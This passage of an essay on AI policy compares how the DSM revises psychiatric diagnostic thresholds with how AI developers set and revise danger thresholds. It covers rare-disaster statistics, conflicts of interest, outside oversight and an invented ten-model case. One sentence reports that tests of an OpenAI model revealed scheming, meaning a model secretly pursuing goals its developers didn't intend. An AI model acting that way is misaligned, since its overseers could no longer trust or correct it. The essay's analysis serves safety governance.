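Kendler's hope that small improvements add up depends on validators. Psychiatrists can follow patients and count how many recover, because illness and recovery are common. AI developers want their thresholds to prevent disasters that are rare or have never occurred, so they have few or no outcomes to count, and nobody would allow a disaster in order to collect data.

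An absence of disasters is weak evidence that a threshold is in the right place. If the chance of a disaster is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly risk of a disaster were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of going three years without one. For ten years without a disaster, the yearly risk that gives the same 5% chance is 26%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

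Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm instead. This is probably most useful in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and investigators can often work out how they happened. It is less useful for biological weapons, because a hundred failed attempts to grow a harmless microbe are little help in estimating the chance of a pandemic. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, which summarises a discussion among AI companies, officials and experts from other industries, reports a warning against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs so much between them.

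Safeguards also make it hard to tell from ordinary experience whether a threshold is too low. Psychiatrists could follow women with three or four depressive symptoms because falling short of the diagnosis didn't remove them from a study. A developer can likewise watch what people do with models below its threshold, and may discover that one of them was dangerous, which would show that the threshold is too high. But it applies safeguards to models above the threshold, so it never sees what would have happened without the safeguards. If nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may have worked or the models may have been harmless. To find out which, the developer has to run an experiment, such as giving a few vetted users a less protected version.

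Pistillo suggests safety cases as another source of corrections. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He wants developers to write one at several stages of a model's development and to update their frameworks when they find gaps in the argument. This could expose a missing step in the account of how harm would occur. Writing safety cases is a weaker check than following patients, because a developer that misunderstands the danger may make the same mistake in its framework and its safety case.

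Kendler's method can therefore improve parts of an AI scheme. Researchers can show that a new test predicts laboratory success better than an old one, and a developer should then prefer it. They can't show in the same way that the new test's threshold is closer than the old one's to the point where disasters become likely.

### Nineteen years against a few months

DSM-5 appeared 19 years after DSM-IV, and even the American Psychiatric Association now considers such intervals too long. Psychiatric Times reported that officials at the association's January 2026 press briefing said earlier editions had quickly become outdated. Digital versions were meant to solve this, but many clinicians kept using the printed book.

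The delay mattered less than it would in AI because depression in 2013 was much the same illness as in 1994, even though psychiatrists' knowledge of it had changed. AI models change within months, and so do the measures of what they can do. The grief diagnosis took more than two and a half years to get from proposal to approval. In that time, a measure that doubled every six months would increase at least 32-fold. A committee working at that speed would approve thresholds based on models that hardly anyone still used.

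New dangers that a framework doesn't cover can also appear. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its best public model was GPT-4. Pistillo points out that about a year later, tests of its o1 model had revealed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The framework had no category for scheming. Anthropic had not finished defining its highest thresholds. A developer that waited for DSM-style evidence before adding a category would have left such gaps open for years.

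Fast progress in AI is not in itself a reason to move an existing threshold. A novice who wants to make a virus needs roughly the same laboratory skills this year as last year, however much the models have improved. Better models will reach the threshold sooner and may make the tests too easy, so the developer needs new tests. It needs to redefine the threshold only if it learns something about the danger itself, for instance that robots have taken over the laboratory work that used to stop novices. Developers can replace tests every few months while changing definitions rarely, and they should record in a change log which of the two has changed.

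### Older risk scales

Koessler and colleagues compared AI with industries that have set limits on risk for decades. They found three main ways of choosing a limit: looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to have been the most common. Maritime regulators, for example, worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each expected death and applied the same ratio to shipping.

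Even in these industries, regulators have not agreed on a limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British regulators accept 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators consider 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The differences between these activities may justify some of the gap, but better data evidently did not lead regulators to a single limit.

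At the AI Action Summit, some participants warned against comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation, because AI systems are new, keep changing, and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. That is a good reason to start early, but AI still lacks comparable accident records.

Aftab compares DSM thresholds with blood pressure cut-offs, a comparison that also appears in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026). AI thresholds are currently more like the DSM's, because doctors can test a blood pressure cut-off against large numbers of heart attacks and strokes, while AI developers have nothing similar to count. Developers could still follow Aftab's advice to the DSM committee and state what evidence supports each threshold and whether a different goal would justify a different one.

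### Who decides what counts as harm

More data would not answer Kinghorn's question of whether patients, individual psychiatrists or the DSM task force should decide what counts as harm. Frances gave the example of a schizophrenia drug that improves patients' lives but shortens them. A trial can measure both effects, but it can't determine how much improvement would make up for a lost year of life.

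AI developers face similar choices. A strict filter on biology questions might stop one attacker but also block thousands of researchers, including some working on vaccines. Participants at the AI Action Summit acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements and that a precise number can hide them. Psychiatric thresholds can hide them too. Aftab writes that the committee reportedly set the minimum duration for prolonged grief at 12 months, longer than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash. That may have been sensible, but nobody could tell from the number that public opinion had played a part.

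Kinghorn's worry about the influence of drug companies is hard to dismiss. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) reports that 57% of the DSM-IV task force had ties to drug companies. For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association required members to disclose their ties, but the figure rose to 69%. It was 83% on the panel for psychotic disorders and 100% on the panel for sleep disorders, where drugs are the usual first treatment. The rules let members accept up to $10,000 a year from industry and own up to $50,000 in drug company shares.

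The problem continued with the 2022 text revision. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues looked up the 92 American physicians who had worked on the revision and were covered by a government database of company payments. Companies had paid 55 of them a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019, or about $258,000 each on average, though a few large payments may account for much of it.

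*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examines 16 publications in which expert panels reviewed the definitions of common conditions, including high blood pressure, asthma and depression. Ten of the panels' proposals widened a definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None of the publications rigorously assessed the harms. On the panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to industry. These figures don't show that the ties changed any decision, because 15 of the 17 members of the one panel that narrowed a definition also had them, and panels without ties were too rare for a useful comparison.

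An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than a psychiatrist who receives a consulting fee, because it decides whether its own product is dangerous. It is more like a drug company writing the criteria for the illness its drug treats. But the drug company gains from false alarms, which bring it more customers, while the developer mostly gains from misses, because a model judged to be below the threshold needs fewer safeguards and can go on sale sooner.

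Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough. In *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), the *PLoS Medicine* editors raised concerns about evidence that disclosure can make bias worse. Cosgrove and Krimsky wanted to keep people with industry ties off the DSM panels wherever possible. If no independent expert was available, they would let the panel consult someone with ties but not give that person a vote. Davis and colleagues later recommended the same rule.

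The rule suits AI fairly well, because outsiders can't do without the developer's knowledge. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers. A developer could therefore supply its test results and argue for a threshold, and someone else could decide. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Regulators have the advantage of answering to a government that voters can remove. They still have interests of their own, such as keeping their country's companies ahead of foreign ones, and they have no special insight into how many researchers it is worth blocking to stop one attacker.

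Frances's remedy was "a lot of checks and balances", which psychiatry has only partly adopted. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), the association's board set up the committee that is planning the next manual. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the association is also asking for input from people with psychiatric conditions. Consulting them may change which harms the committee considers, but the association still makes the decisions.

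### Quick revision or promises made in advance

Supporters of quick revision can point out that the first thresholds were guesses. Anthropic began by requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves, then concluded that the ability didn't justify them. If a law had fixed that requirement in 2023, the company might have spent its effort on the wrong danger. Pistillo reports a related complaint that the frameworks lacked clear procedures for regular updates. Phillips explained support for quick revision in psychiatry with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that science is a continuing exploration and not a collection of truths. On that view, a committee needn't wait for the final truth before making changes.

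The case for binding developers in advance rests on their incentives. When a developer finds a fault in the definition of a threshold that a finished model is about to cross, the fault may be real and the people who found it sincere, but they would probably have looked less hard for faults if the definition had favoured release.

A developer that promises to stay below a fixed level of risk is tempted to underestimate the risk instead of raising the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with forming the idea, getting the materials, producing a larger quantity, preparing the weapon and releasing it. Each assessor would find it harder to steer the overall result, but small biases would still compound. If the overall estimate is the product of five numbers and each is 20%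 too low, the result is only about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The two sides are easier to reconcile if a developer fixes the amount of risk it will accept but leaves its tests and safeguards open to revision. Koessler and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage of risk thresholds, since a limit on harm doesn't lock in safety measures that later turn out to be premature. The developer could also promise that a looser definition will apply only to models it hasn't started to train. Loosening a definition would then not help it release a finished model. But a harmless model might have to keep unnecessary safeguards because of an acknowledged mistake in the old definition.

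Neither promise does much to constrain a developer that can withdraw it as easily as it made it. Anthropic's pledge to pause was public and fairly clear, and the company still replaced it. A promise binds a developer only if someone else can enforce it, for example a regulator under a law or a customer under a contract.

### Ten models and two tests

An invented case shows where the positions conflict. A developer has judged whether its models could help novices make a biological weapon by asking 100 troubleshooting questions, with a threshold of 60. It wants to switch to a test in which the model plans whole experiments and experts grade the plans, with a threshold of 50. It fixes this number before anyone scores a model, then runs both tests on ten models:

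| Model | Old test (threshold 60) | New test (threshold 50) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 15 | None, below both |
| B | 31 | 20 | None, below both |
| C | 38 | 24 | None, below both |
| D | 45 | 33 | None, below both |
| E | 52 | 56 | Now above |
| F | 58 | 41 | None, below both |
| G | 63 | 44 | Now below |
| H | 67 | 47 | Now below |
| I | 74 | 61 | None, above both |
| J | 88 | 79 | None, above both |

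The number of models above the threshold falls only from four to three, but three models cross it. If the developer had chosen the new threshold after seeing the scores, it could have picked the result it wanted. A threshold of 43 would have kept G and H above it, and one of 57 would have kept E below.

The developer gives E stronger safeguards immediately because of its new score. It keeps the existing safeguards on G and H until there is better evidence that they are harmless. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for both adding and removing safeguards is a 10% chance of danger, but it usually takes much more evidence to show that a small chance of disaster is below 10% than to show that it is above.

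That evidence could be very expensive. Suppose the developer wants a laboratory trial with an 80% chance of detecting whether G doubles a novice's odds of success. In the trial with 153 novices, doubling the odds would have meant raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 820 participants by the standard formula. If the developer has to run such a trial for every model it wants to reclassify, it will hardly ever loosen anything. A trial that measures progress on the intermediate steps could be smaller, because more people complete them, but success at those steps is less direct evidence about the whole task.

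An outside body then decides whether G and H can lose their safeguards. The developer presents its evidence but has no vote. The body also schedules another review of all three models for twelve months later. Without that review, E might keep its safeguards for years because of one score, much as some old diagnoses have stayed in the DSM.

None of the people in the psychiatric debate has considered such a case, but their arguments suggest where they would object:

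| Position | Step it would probably reject | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frances | Replacing the old test | Nobody has shown that the new test predicts harm better, and near-ties should go to the existing rule |
| Kendler | Reclassifying E on one score | Every change needs convincing evidence that it is an improvement |
| Waterman | Making G and H wait for a large trial | People who don't understand the causes should keep their scheme easy to change |
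| Hinderliter | Keeping G and H above the line by default | The old test never had to meet the standard that now protects its results |
| Supporters of quick revision | Giving the decision to an outside body | It takes longer, and outsiders know less about the models |
| Supporters of advance commitment | Applying the new test to finished models | The developer already knows which models it wants to release |

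Frances would probably approve of the outside body, since he wanted the DSM to have broader supervision than one professional association could provide. Kinghorn's objection applies to the assumption that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the body estimates that G has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Under that assumption the cut-off is 10%, so G keeps its safeguards. If a miss is only three times as bad, the cut-off rises to 25% and G loses them, even though the evidence about G is the same.
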